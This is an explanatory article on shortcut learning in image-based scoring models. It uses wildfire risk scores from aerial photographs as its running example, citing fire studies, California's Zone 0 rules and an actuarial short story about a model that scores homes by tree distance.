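# Shortcut learning in image-based scoring models trained on small labelled sets

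## What an image scoring model is and what counts as a shortcut

An image-based scoring model takes a picture and returns a number or an ordered grade. For example, it might give an aerial photograph of a house a wildfire risk score from 0 to 3, or estimate breast density from a mammogram. Developers train the model on pictures that already have a label, which is a score or a recorded outcome. For specialised tasks, they often have only a few thousand labelled pictures.

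These models can fail through shortcut learning, in which a model learns a rule that reproduces the labels but has little to do with why the labels are right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows well on grass but misclassify a cow on a beach. The classifiers relied heavily on the grass, and a test using only pasture photographs would not reveal this.

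### From photograph to score

*Multi-Modal Building Inspection via Perceiver IO Fusion of Satellite and Street-Level Imagery* (Sombekke, Wijnhoven and Oswald, 2026) describes a system that predicts which features a roof has (chimneys, dormers, solar panels) and what the roof is made of. A risk-scoring model processes an image in the same steps. The software first cuts a 42-by-42-metre square, centred on the building, out of an aerial or satellite photograph. The square goes into an encoder, a large network that someone else has already trained on many pictures. The encoder in this system is DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled photographs. It turns the square into a list of a few hundred numbers, and a much smaller model, the head, turns that list into a prediction.

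For a risk score, the head can be a weighted sum, $s = w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_d z_d + b$, where the $z$'s are the numbers the encoder outputs. Training on the labelled images sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Rounding $s$ gives a grade.

Then comes the test. Developers set aside some of the labelled pictures before training, usually at random, and check afterwards how well the model scores them. Sombekke and colleagues used 85% of their 61,672 roof segments for training and kept 7.5% for tuning and 7.5% for the final test. (They split by segment, and one building can have several, so the split does not by itself keep two pieces of the same roof on the same side.)

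Developers can freeze the encoder and train only the head, which is called linear probing when the head is a single linear layer, or they can fine-tune, which trains the encoder too. *SatDINO* (2025), a study of encoders for satellite images, gives a typical recipe for each. Its linear probe adds one new linear layer to a frozen encoder and trains that layer for 25 passes through the data at a learning rate (the size of each correction) of 0.001. Its fine-tuning runs keep the same set-up but unfreeze every layer and lower the learning rate to 0.00001, so that each correction changes the pretrained network only slightly.

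Fine-tuned models usually perform better than linear probes on images similar to the training images. In *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a benchmark for recognising critical infrastructure from above, linear probes lost 5–18% of their F1 score (a measure that counts both misses and false alarms) when the training data was cut to 30% of its original size, while fine-tuned models lost 27%. But the probes had started from a low level, and the best model trained on the reduced data was still fine-tuned.

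Fine-tuning can lose its advantage over a frozen encoder when the images change. *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?* (2025) compares the two methods at detecting changes between satellite images. At full resolution, one model reached an F1 of 88.7 when fine-tuned and 81.5 with its encoder frozen. At a quarter of the resolution, the fine-tuned version did worse, at 63.6 against 69.3, with a spread of about three points on each figure. *FACT* (2026), a paper on choosing which images to label, describes a likely mechanism, in which training the whole network on a small labelled set distorts features that were already good, and does so differently for images that resemble the training set and images that do not.

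Choosing an encoder is also risky. *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (2026) reports that pretraining on satellite or aerial images made three encoders better than their generic counterparts and two worse, one of them by up to 22.5 points. The differences were largest when only 1–5% of the data was labelled.

None of these choices rules out a shortcut, because the encoder's list of numbers describes the lawn and the neighbour's shed as well as the house, and the head can base the score on any of them.

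### Labels that copy an expert and labels that record an outcome

In the summer of 2019, trained assessors from local fire districts scored 461 homes in a lakeside community in Grand County, Colorado, mostly from the roadside. Wildfire specialists had used their judgement to decide how many points each attribute was worth. Out of 1,000 points, a wood-shake roof counts for 300 and a narrow driveway for 10. The East Troublesome Fire reached the community in October 2020, so Meldrum, Barth and colleagues (2022), in *Parcel-Level Risk Affects Wildfire Outcomes*, could compare the expert scores with the outcomes for the same houses.

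Of the 352 homes with complete assessments, 23 burned down. Each extra 100 points in the experts' scores was associated with a rise of about 5 percentage points in the chance of loss. But the scores of destroyed and surviving homes overlapped a great deal, and much of the risk seemed to come from neighbouring properties.

A photograph of one of those houses could be labelled with either the assessors' points or whether the house later burned. A model trained on the points can at best reproduce the assessors' judgement, including their mistakes. Training on whether the house burned uses actual outcomes instead, but these depended partly on wind and fire crews, which a photograph taken a year earlier cannot show.

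Outcome records can also contain shortcuts. Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Explainable GeoAI for urban wildfire structure loss*, used the state fire agency's inspections after the Palisades Fire of January 2025, which destroyed 5,566 of the 9,883 homes in their sample. They labelled uninspected buildings as unknown rather than undamaged. They also excluded the inspectors' notes on eaves and similar details. Eave type was missing for 69.2% of destroyed homes and 0.3% of undamaged ones, so a blank field was a strong sign that a home had been destroyed.

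Some projects use both kinds of label. In *The effect of variable labels on deep learning models* (2022), researchers trained models to reproduce readers' breast-density scores, then tested the models' scores against cancer risk. Every model trained on readers' scores showed a significant relationship with risk. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), which concerns the recovery of neurological patients, uses observed outcomes where they are trustworthy and adds expert assessments, as a different form of supervision, only for the uncertain cases. The outcome label is similarly uncertain when a house survives because a fire crew protected it.

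The kind of label also determines what counts as a good reason for a score. With an expert label, a good reason is anything the expert weighed, while with an outcome label it is anything that makes houses burn, including things the expert never thought to write down.

### Cue, spurious correlation and shortcut

An invented county has 4,000 aerial photographs of houses, and an inspector has labelled each one high or low risk. A *cue* is any property of an image that a model can use to predict the label. Solar panels, which appear as dark blue rectangles on a roof, would be one. *Expert features* are the properties a specialist would use to justify the score, such as a wooden deck against the wall. *Orbital Underwriting*, a short story from the Society of Actuaries, is about a start-up that scores homes from satellite photographs and hopes to sell the scores to insurers. The wildfire expert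 in the story starts with the first five feet around the house, where nothing should be able to burn.

Suppose most houses with panels stand in one new development, where the builder also laid tile roofs and gravel borders. Panels then go with low risk in the collected photographs, even though they don't stop embers. This is a *spurious correlation*, a link that holds in the data but not for a reason relevant to the task. A model that returns "low risk" wherever the panels' blue rectangles appear is following a *shortcut*. An old timber house with firewood under the windows and new panels on the roof is a *conflicting case*, because the cue suggests low risk but the correct label is high risk. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls these "bias-conflicting examples" and notes that a learner can use them to avoid the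 spurious feature.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that solves both the training data and a test set drawn at random from the same source, but fails when the data change in a systematic way. Only some of the rules that solve the training data also solve the random test set, and fewer still keep working on the changed data. The intended solution is in this last group.

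Their toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. The network could have separated them equally well by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. It learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes around. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the right answer, and the paper concedes that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging.

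Steinmann and colleagues (2024) sought a more exact definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, partly because researchers had been studying the same problem under several names. In their definition, the task determines a set of relevant input features, $F_{\text{relevant}}$, and any correlation between the target and a feature outside that set is spurious, even if it is perfect. The correlation may exist in the world, as with waterbirds, which spend more time near water, or it may come from how the data were collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. A shortcut occurs only when a model bases its decision on a spurious correlation. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the task. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird's own features would not.

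The last step of that definition, from a correlation in the data to a decision in the model, needs separate evidence. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes datasets with five deliberately planted correlations and reports four cases in which a model had learned one as a shortcut. Sombekke and colleagues blacked out the building in each satellite image and trained a model on what was left. It still reached a mean average precision of 0.696 on roof elements, compared with 0.891 for the full image and about 0.12 for a random ranking, based on their label counts. Some of that performance may come from leakage, since the blacked-out patch keeps the outline of the roof and some footprints in the data are in the wrong place, but the surroundings clearly contain a usable cue. The experiment cannot show whether the model trained on full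 images relied on that cue.

The two definitions differ on rules that rely on one relevant feature and ignore the rest. Geirhos and colleagues count these rules as shortcuts. One of their examples is a classifier that relies on texture, a real attribute of animals, and so labels a cat with elephant skin an elephant. Under Steinmann and colleagues' wording, a correlation with a relevant feature is not spurious. The difference matters for wildfire scores because trees close to a house are a real hazard, and the model in the Society of Actuaries' story scores mainly by the nearest tree branch. Geirhos and colleagues' broader definition is more useful there, because a rule that ignores nearly everything an expert would weigh will fail on the same houses whether or not its one cue is relevant.

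*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) puts the condition in terms of information. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part and requires

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{in deployment}.$$

Under this definition, the spurious part adds information about the label $y$ during training that the core part lacks, and adds none once the model is in use. The definition leaves out the common case where the core features fully determine the label. If the inspector's grade follows exactly from things the photograph shows, no other cue can add information about it, so the county has no spurious feature by this definition, even though a model may still rely on the panels. *Large Learning Rates* treats this situation, with an imperfect spurious feature, as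 a canonical case.

The information view probably fits aerial photographs better than it first seems. The camera cannot record the mesh over the vents or the doormat under the porch. If solar panels are more common on newer houses, and newer houses have better vents, the panels give the model accurate information that the visible expert features do not, although the association no longer holds in the next county.

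### Why a random hold-out test misses a shortcut and catches overfitting

Suppose the panels match the inspector's label in 95% of the 4,000 photographs, and the developers set aside 1,000 at random. Because the draw is random, about 950 of these will agree with the panel rule and about 50 will be conflicting cases, as in the training set. A model that uses only the panels will score about 95%, and so will a model that weighs roof, deck and firewood as the inspector does but gets one house in twenty wrong. In a county with equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk houses, where panels are equally common on both, the first model's accuracy would drop to 50%, while the second's should stay near 95%.

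A test that breaks up the familiar combinations would separate the models, whereas a bigger hold-out set would only measure the 95% more precisely. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) makes this distinction for robot controllers that follow spoken or written instructions. Its ordinary evaluation keeps the pairings of task and visual cue from training, and its harder one recombines them. Farajpoor and Narimani found that the choice of split can change results substantially, with their best model's score falling from 0.92 on random splits to 0.75 when whole one-kilometre blocks were held out (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

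Tuning on held-out data has the same problem. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on three standard benchmarks in which the validation set, the data used for choosing settings, has the same spurious correlation as the training set. Choosing the settings with the highest average validation score therefore does not steer the model away from the shortcut. The paper's main measure of robustness is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of cue and label that the model handles worst, because it shows how the model performs on the small groups in which cue and label conflict.

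Overfitting is a different fault from shortcut learning. An overfitted model relies on accidental details of particular training pictures, such as the red trampoline behind one high-risk house. The trampoline doesn't help the model score new houses, so accuracy might be 100% in training and 60% on the hold-out set, and developers can see at once that something is wrong. More photographs from the same county would reduce overfitting, since such accidents do not repeat, but they would not fix the problem with the panels, because the same correlation would appear in each new batch. Geirhos and colleagues make the same observation about datasets that are orders of magnitude larger.

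The two faults can also occur in one model, and the hold-out test is then misleading in a subtler way. Holstege and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 1,000 training points in which a spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and added many features that were pure noise. With enough noise features, the standard linear classifier used the spurious feature for most of the points and fitted the remaining tenth with noise, in effect memorising the conflicting cases that could have corrected it.

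In the invented county, a model like that would score 100% in training and roughly 95% on the hold-out set. A stronger penalty on large weights may not help, though most developers would try one because they would take the gap for mild overfitting. Holstege and colleagues show that the penalty falls hardest on directions in which the encoder's numbers vary little, so if the panels account for a lot of the variation between photographs, the penalty weakens the panel rule least.

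## The tree-distance example: a wildfire score that follows the nearest branch

The fictional model that scores houses by their nearest tree branch comes from "Orbital Underwriting", a short story by the actuary John Blocher. The story won a $200 prize for "most unique use of technology" in the Society of Actuaries' *Speculative Spectacular Fiction & Art Contest*. Stolyarov, another entrant, dates the contest to 2022–2023 in *How Many Actuaries Does It Take to Change a Light Bulb?*

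In the Society of Actuaries story, the start-up, Orbital, has satellite photographs of 1,000 properties and an AI that scores each one from 0 (uninsurable) to 3 (the best risk). The AI calculates the score to one decimal place and rounds it. Jack, who has just finished his actuarial exams, looks through a sample from each category and notices that no house in the best category has a branch within 35 feet (about 11 metres), while every house in the worst category does. He doesn't describe the two middle categories, so other factors may have influenced those scores.

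Orbital then brings in Emily Liu, a wildfire expert. One of the best-scoring properties looks to Jack like a "lunar landscape", with only rocks and dust for 200 feet around the house. Emily worries that a score like this would push owners to cut down all their trees. She also thinks it puts the wrong danger first. Distance to the nearest tree matters mostly in a crown fire, which burns through the treetops, but a character in the story attributes up to 90% of property losses to embers, without giving a source. Embers can land far ahead of the fire, in a gutter full of leaves or on a doormat, so Emily starts with the first five feet around the house.

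She and Jack spend the next two days adjusting the AI. One of her suggestions is to give the top score only when a property has trees at a safe distance, and to deduct points when it has none. They stop when they are satisfied with the scores. Nobody compares the scores with what happened to real houses in a fire.

Blocher's AI was given the rules for defensible space, the zone around a house where owners manage vegetation and other fuel to slow or stop a wildfire, and was asked to pick a score. It did not learn from expert scores or any other labels, so a spurious correlation in a labelled set cannot have caused the fault. Emily's explanation is that the AI had all the rules but not her sense of which ones matter most. The story therefore shows the symptom of shortcut learning, a score that follows one visible thing, but not its usual cause.

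A trained model could develop the same fault through ordinary shortcut learning. Suppose Emily had graded the 1,000 photographs herself, and houses with trees close by also tended to have leafy gutters and wooden decks. A model fitted to her grades could reproduce most of them from tree distance alone. That fault would be harder to fix than the one in the story, because she would have no written rule to correct.

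### What makes a house burn

A tree beside a house could plausibly help a wildfire burn the house down. In *Housing arrangement and vegetation factors associated with single-family home survival*, a study of the 2018 Camp Fire, Knapp, Valachovic and colleagues (2021) describe three ways a wildfire can ignite a building: embers, radiant heat and direct flame. Embers can travel several kilometres. Some ignite a deck or enter through a vent, while others set fire to mulch, leaf litter, a fence or the house next door, which then heats or ignites the building. A nearby tree is one of many things that can add leaf litter, heat and flame.

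The Camp Fire destroyed 18,804 structures in northern California, including most of the town of Paradise. Firefighters concentrated on saving lives, so few homes had anyone defending them, and whether a home survived depended largely on the house itself and its surroundings. Knapp and colleagues randomly sampled 400 of the town's 7,949 single-family homes, with half the sample built before 1997 and half since. From aerial images, they measured tree canopy cover before the fire and each home's distance from the nearest structure that burned. They then modelled each home's probability of survival, weighting the sample to represent the whole town.

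The strongest predictors were the distance to the nearest destroyed structure, the number of structures destroyed within 100 metres, and the canopy cover within 100 metres. Homes were substantially more likely to survive if they were more than 18 metres from a destroyed structure and trees covered less than 53% of the ground between 30 and 100 metres away. Trees therefore mattered through the amount of canopy in the surrounding area, which the distance to the nearest branch does not measure. Most of the damage to surviving homes seemed to come from the heat of nearby burning structures or from combustible things close to the walls.

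Nobody knows before a fire which structures will burn, so a scoring model could not use the first two predictors directly. It could instead use the distance to the nearest structure of any kind, which in Paradise was highly correlated with the distance to the nearest destroyed one.

In *Exploring urban vegetation type and defensible space's role in building loss* (2025), Escobedo, Yadav and colleagues, most of them at the US Forest Service, looked more closely at the plants. They used satellite images of Paradise and of Ventura, on the southern California coast, taken just before each burned. The fires destroyed 35% of the 1,230 buildings inside the perimeter in Ventura and 88% of the 16,319 in Paradise. The researchers classified the ground as trees, shrubs, low plants or bare ground, and drew three rings around each building, at 0–2, 2–10 and 10–30 metres. For each ring, they fitted a flowchart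 of yes-or-no thresholds to predict which buildings the fire would destroy.

In the innermost ring in Ventura, the flowchart predicted destruction where bare ground covered less than about 20% of the ring and the trees looked dry on a satellite moisture index. It predicted survival for the other 94% of buildings, including homes with moist trees beside them. Escobedo and colleagues suggest that tree crowns may sometimes shield a house from embers. They also saw many places where a burning house had scorched a tree rather than caught fire from it.

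The Paradise flowchart used a threshold close to the one in the story. In the outer ring, it predicted destruction for the 86% of buildings that had scattered trees within 10.01 metres, or about 33 feet. But the ring began at 10 metres, so the threshold only separates buildings with trees at the ring's inner edge from the rest. And because 88% of the town's buildings burned, a prediction of destruction would usually be right wherever the trees were. In Ventura's outer ring, a small branch of the flowchart, with about 1% of the buildings, did the opposite and predicted destruction where the nearest trees were more than 14.4 metres away.

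These thresholds are uncertain. Escobedo and colleagues warn that their method can choose wrong splits when the inputs are correlated, and that the moisture index closely follows how green and plentiful the vegetation is. "Dry trees" may therefore partly measure how many trees there were. The study's "bare ground" category includes gravel and concrete, but also mulch, leaf litter and wooden decks, which burn. An AI that rewards bare ground in photographs could likewise group flammable materials with gravel and concrete. Drawing on other studies as well as their own, Escobedo and colleagues conclude that building density, wooden fences and decks near homes, firefighting and weather matter most, and that the make-up of a plot's vegetation matters much less.

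*Fire risk to structures in California's Wildland-Urban Interface* (2025) also identifies the spacing of buildings as a critical factor, in combination with exposure to the fire, fire-resistant construction and defensible space. (The wildland-urban interface is where houses meet or mix with wild vegetation.) A classifier built from many small decision trees predicted with 82% accuracy which structures survived. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of the structures burned, because answering "destroyed" for every building in Paradise would have been right 88% of the time. The paper also estimates that fire-resistant construction and defensible space could hypothetically cut losses by 52%.

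Researchers disagree more about how much it helps to clear the ground beside the house. The Los Angeles Times' *State approves 'Zone Zero' fire-safe landscaping rules* (2026) cites a UC Berkeley study of five major California fires between 2017 and 2020. In that study, 20% of properties with no precautions survived, compared with 37% of those whose owners had cleared vegetation from the first five feet and 48% of those with comprehensive defensible space and fire-resistant construction. The Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety surveyed 252 homes after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. According to The Spokesman-Review's *As California delays 'zone zero' wildfire protection rules*, the fires destroyed 27% of homes where plants or other combustible material covered more than half of the first five feet, and 9% where it covered less than a quarter. But *An analysis of factors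 influencing structure loss*, another study of the Camp Fire, finds only a weak association between defensible space and survival, and gives more importance to windows, eaves, vents and siding.

The gap between 27% and 9% probably overstates the effect of clearing alone, since owners who clear the ground may also have replaced their vents or windows. The insurance industry, which supported rules on the first five feet, also backs the institute. Still, the physical mechanism is well understood, and the weak result comes from a fire in which burning houses ignited the houses next to them, so one cleared yard may not have been enough.

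On this evidence, tree distance is not a spurious cue for a model that predicts which houses will burn, but it is a poor basis for the whole score. None of these studies supports a general cut-off at 35 feet.

### California's rules for the first five feet

California has spent six years trying to regulate the expert's first five feet, which the state calls Zone 0. A 2020 law required the state's Board of Forestry and Fire Protection to write the rules by the start of 2023. The board missed that date, and after the Los Angeles fires the governor gave it until the end of 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'Zone zero' rule could be California's wildfire savior — or its environmental undoing* (2025), the August 2025 draft would have banned any landscaping material that embers were likely to ignite, including grass and shrubs, with exceptions for small potted plants and well-pruned trees.

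Many homeowners doubted that the evidence justified removing healthy plants. The Los Angeles Times' *How Zone Zero, designed to protect California homes from wildfire* (2025) describes a visit by state officials to the area burned by the Eaton Fire. The officials pointed out a house that they said had survived because no vegetation was close to it. Residents pointed to a house across the street that had plenty of plants and had also survived. Bloomberg Government's *California to Miss Fire Home-Protection Rules Deadline Again* (2025) reported that in December the board postponed further work until March 2026.

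On 19 August 2026 the board unanimously adopted a compromise. It bans all plants within one foot of a house, and firewood, mulch and most other combustible materials within five feet. Wooden fences may not touch the house. KPBS's *California passes the toughest wildfire rules in the U.S. for home landscaping* (2026) adds that lawns, flowers and other non-woody plants up to 18 inches tall can stay in the rest of the five-foot zone if they are not directly under the roofline. Trees can stay too, if owners trim the branches five feet back from the building.

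The rules cover about 2 million homes in the areas with the greatest fire hazard. Once they take effect, new houses must comply immediately, while owners of existing houses have three years to remove combustible material and five to make the more extensive changes. The rules take effect only after the state's Office of Administrative Law approves and files them. The board submitted them on 28 August, according to the law firm Best Best & Krieger's *California Board of Forestry Adopts Emergency "Zone 0" Regulations Under AB 3074* (2026).

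A house with a well-trimmed oak whose branches end ten feet from the wall could comply with these rules, but the AI in the story never gave such a house its top score. A house surrounded by 200 feet of bare dirt, with firewood stacked against the wall, would break the rules but could still get the top score. Both houses would be conflicting cases for a model trained to predict compliance.

### Three kinds of cue

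The oak and the solar panels from the invented county need different treatment, even though a model could misuse either. One way to tell cues apart is to ask what would happen if someone changed the cue and nothing else.

If a roofer removes the solar panels, the house is as likely to burn as it was before. The panels are a cue with no causal role. With $do(\cdot)$ for a change that someone makes deliberately,

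$$P(\text{burns} \mid \text{panels}) \neq P(\text{burns} \mid \text{no panels}), \qquad P(\text{burns} \mid do(\text{panels})) = P(\text{burns} \mid do(\text{no panels})).$$

The first expression compares houses as the photographs show them, and the second compares the same houses with panels added or removed.

Cutting back a branch that hangs over the roof may lower the risk, but the neighbour's house is still six metres away and the gutter still has leaves in it. Tree distance affects the risk but determines only part of it, so a model that relies on it will misjudge houses where the other hazards are unusually high or low.

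A cue can also be part of the label's definition. If the label is "complies with Zone 0", trimming a branch back from three feet to six feet from the building can change the correct label, whether or not a fire ever occurs. Flood-damage labels can work the same way if the scale counts water around a building as part of the damage. A model is right to rely on such a cue, and goes wrong only if it ignores the rest of the definition, such as the ban on mulch or attached fences.

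The distance to the nearest branch can therefore be a different kind of cue depending on the label. It is a causal cue when the label records whether the house burned, but if the label records compliance, the distance is part of what compliance means. When the label is an expert's grade, the kind of cue depends on how the expert graded. A scoring form that awards points for tree clearance makes the distance part of the label, while an expert who judges the whole scene may hardly have considered it.

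Developers can safely hide the solar panels from a model because it should not be using them anyway. Hiding the trees would discard real information about fire, and a model that cannot detect branches near the roof cannot assess compliance with Zone 0. A better remedy is to make the model account for the deck and the roof as well, for example by scoring from named features.

A cue may be partly causal and partly a stand-in for something else. Large plots leave room for trees far from the house, and they usually put the neighbours further away too. In the story, Emily says that a large tree has to be planted about 70 feet from the house to keep its mature branches 35 feet away, and that an average yard extends only about 100 feet. If distant trees mostly occur on large plots, a model trained on burned and surviving houses may attribute to tree distance some of the protection that comes from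 the spacing between buildings. It would then overestimate how much safer a house becomes when its owner fells a tree, because felling the tree doesn't change the distance to the neighbour's house.

### What a photograph from above cannot show

The photograph doesn't show vent mesh or doormats. In the story, Emily also doubts that a satellite image can distinguish a fire-resistant roof or wall from a poor one, or show whether someone has removed a tree's lower branches to keep a ground fire from climbing it. An attached wooden deck or fence is easier to see, as is a woodpile in the open.

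Knapp and colleagues did not measure the grass, shrubs and garden plants around the homes in Paradise, because the canopy often covered them. They also left out small sheds, partly because these were hard to count consistently under trees. A scoring model using the same kind of image would lack the same information, especially on the wooded plots where fuel on the ground is a particular concern.

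The features hidden from above are among the first that fire researchers recommend changing. In an announcement from UC Agriculture and Natural Resources, Stephen Quarles, one of Knapp's co-authors, suggests vents that keep embers out, tempered glass in the windows and guards that stop leaves collecting in the gutters. Vents under the eaves can't be seen from above, and windows mostly can't either.

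A model trained on which houses burned may still learn something about vents and windows through a proxy, such as solar panels or the age of the house, which it could estimate from the roof and the street layout. In Paradise, 11.5% of homes built before 1997 survived, compared with 38.5% of those built later. Since 2008, California has required ember-resistant vents and other protective features on new homes in high fire-hazard areas.

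Even researchers who know when a house was built have trouble explaining why newer houses survive wildfires more often. In Paradise, 37% of homes built in the eleven years before the 2008 building code survived, compared with 44% of those built after it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Escobedo and colleagues cite a study by Baylis and Boomhower in which homes built in 2010 or later were 15 percentage points less likely to burn than homes built in 1985 under similar wildfire conditions. The newer building code may explain some of that advantage, but a house's age is also correlated with the condition of its materials and the kind of street it stands on.

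The proxy fails for an old house with new vents. Its owner has paid to reduce the risk, but the photograph looks the same, so the score doesn't change. More photographs would not solve this problem. In the story, Emily proposes asking homeowners about the items that the camera can't record.

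## How a small labelled set ties a cue to the label

A model can rely on tree distance only if tree distance predicts the labels. Developers often create this link unknowingly when they choose the photographs and the source of the labels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* traces links that exist only in a dataset to measurement error and to selection bias, which arises when the photographs are not a random sample of the places the model will later score. A small set adds to the problem because, as the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) points out, limited data often fit several rules equally well, and a model then tends to adopt the simplest.

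### Which photographs, and whose judgement

An insurer might take its high-risk photographs from a forested canyon where it has cancelled policies, and its low-risk ones from a suburb on the plain. Any difference between the two places would then predict the label, including the trees, the bends in the road and the length of the shadows. Photographing both high-risk and low-risk houses in each place would weaken most of these links.

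Developers who drop confusing-looking photographs can strengthen the link between a cue and the label, because many of those photographs will be cases where the two conflict. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of keeping only easy images from Waterbirds, a standard set of about 4,800 training images made by pasting photographs of landbirds and waterbirds onto backgrounds of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the images. The researchers trained one model to identify easy images, then trained another on the easiest 40%. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, was 30.2%, compared with 58.2% for a model trained on a random 40%. Average accuracy hardly differed, at 95.2% and 96.6% respectively.

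An expert's rule of thumb can also tie a cue to the label. Grading 3,000 photographs at one a minute takes 50 hours. Partway through, the expert may start judging by the trees, and look for a deck or a woodpile only when the trees leave the grade in doubt. The labels then follow tree distance more closely than they would if the expert judged each photograph carefully. A hold-out set can't reveal the problem, because the same tired expert graded it, so a model that has copied the habit will do well on it. Regrading a few hundred photographs slowly, without seeing the first grades, would show how often the habit changed the label.

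### Labels copied from a map

Developers can avoid paying an expert to label images by copying labels from an existing map. Shen, Seneviratne and colleagues (2023) labelled 91,872 aerial photographs this way for *FireRisk*. They used Wildfire Hazard Potential, a US Department of Agriculture map that divides the country into squares 270 metres on a side and assigns each to one of seven classes: five grades of hazard from very low to very high, one for water, and one for land that can't burn. For each square they sampled, they downloaded the matching aerial photograph and cropped it to 270 by 270 pixels.

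Each label therefore describes 7.3 hectares of land. A house with a 200-square-metre roof takes up less than 0.3% of that. All the houses in a square get the same label, even if one has a wood-shake roof and firewood against the wall and its neighbour has tiles and gravel, so a model can't learn from these labels what makes one house in a square more dangerous than another.

The map's makers computed the hazard labels from simulated fires, maps of fuel and vegetation, and the locations of past fires. Shen and colleagues remark that the correlation between forest cover and fire danger is evident from sample images alone. Because the labels are based partly on vegetation, a model that grades squares by forest cover captures much of what they measure. Forest cover would be a shortcut, however, if an insurer used the model's output to compare two houses on one street.

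The best model Shen and colleagues tested chose the right class for 65.3% of the validation images. It recognised 87.5% of the water squares but only 49.6% of those with very high hazard, and many of its wrong answers were neighbouring classes. The results support the claim that photographs contain some of the information in the map. The researchers go further and conclude that photographs alone are a valid basis for assessing fire risk, but they compared the models' answers only with the map, not with later fires.

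Adjacent squares can also resemble each other in both appearance and hazard (spatial autocorrelation). For this reason, Shen and colleagues took only a spaced sample of the map's points. Spacing removes near-copies, but two photographs from the same large forest may still be split between the training and validation sets.

### Traces of the camera

The equipment that took a picture can also become linked to the label. The FireRisk photographs come from a national programme in which each state collects its own images, and Shen and colleagues mention that the resolution is inconsistent in some states. If a dry state has many high-hazard squares and slightly sharper images than other states, sharpness predicts the label, although a person would probably never notice the difference. Hospital scanners can create the same kind of link in medical images.

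Models do learn from traces as faint as those left by JPEG compression. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG compression settings to each subject in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted by subject. They then recompressed every photograph, using its subject's setting for a chosen share of the photographs and a random setting for the rest. They varied that share and trained a network on each version of the collection. When the share was larger, the network's features contained more information about the JPEG setting, and a mismatched setting impaired its recognition of the subject more.

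Strong links lowered the network's accuracy on the original test photographs but raised it on test photographs that the researchers had compressed in the same way as the training set. A developer who tested only on the compressed photographs would have thought the model was improving. The features also contained more information about the camera's make and aperture, which the experiment had not manipulated. The network seems to have become sensitive to faint pixel patterns in general.

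The researchers also found naturally occurring links between camera settings and the topics of photographs. Among roughly 40 million captioned web photographs, for example, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The researchers drew three subsets of 6.4 million images in which these links were weaker, natural and stronger. The model trained on the subset with the strongest links had the worst recognition overall, and camera traces interfered with its recognition most. A pretrained encoder may therefore be sensitive to cameras before a developer adds any labels. DINOv2, the encoder in the roof-inspection system, is reportedly among the least sensitive.

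### When the shortcut wins the comparison

Suppose an expert has labelled 3,000 houses as high or low risk, and the rule "high risk if a branch comes within 35 feet" agrees with 94% of the labels. The rule conflicts with the expert's label on the other 180 houses. If the developers set aside 300 houses at random for testing, about 18 of them will be conflicting cases.

They have two models to choose between. One follows the branch rule. The other reads the roof, the deck and the rest of the expert features, but gets 8% of houses wrong, perhaps because trees hide some of the decks. If its mistakes are equally common in both kinds of house, the test comes out like this:

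| | Follows the branch rule | Reads the expert features |
|---|---|---|
| 282 houses where the rule and the label agree | 282 right | about 259 right |
| 18 conflicting cases | 0 right | about 17 right |
| Accuracy on all 300 | 94% | 92% |
| Accuracy where the rule agrees with only 70% of labels | 70% | 92% |

The developers would probably choose the branch rule. Its lead is only about six houses, but it would score higher on roughly four out of five random test sets, and on almost all test sets of 3,000 houses.

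Combining the two sources of information may not help either. If high and low risk are equally common and mistakes in reading the expert features are unrelated to the branches, the branch is more likely to match the label whenever it and the reading disagree. The most accurate policy on this labelled set is therefore to follow the branch and ignore the deck, though an unusually clear view of a dangerous deck could still justify going against the branch.

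In another county, large old trees might stand beside well-kept houses, and the branch rule might agree with the expert on only 70% of houses. The first model's accuracy would fall to 70%. The second would stay at 92% if roofs and decks are as easy to read there. The second model is more accurate whenever the branch rule agrees with the expert on fewer than 92% of houses.

The original test set was already enough to distinguish the two models, since one gets none of the 18 conflicting cases right and the other gets nearly all of them. But the developers can pick out those 18 houses only if they already suspect that a model is relying on the branches.

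### Links that arise by chance

Some cues match the labels by luck. Among the encoder's hundreds of numbers, a few irrelevant ones will happen to be higher for the high-risk houses. Among $m$ irrelevant cues and $n$ independent images, the largest chance correlation is roughly

$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

For a single irrelevant cue, the correlation in the sample varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.018 for 3,000 images. If you draw $m$ values from a bell curve, the one furthest from the middle will be about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations away, which is 3.7 for 1,000 cues. The formula multiplies these two numbers, giving a correlation of 0.07.

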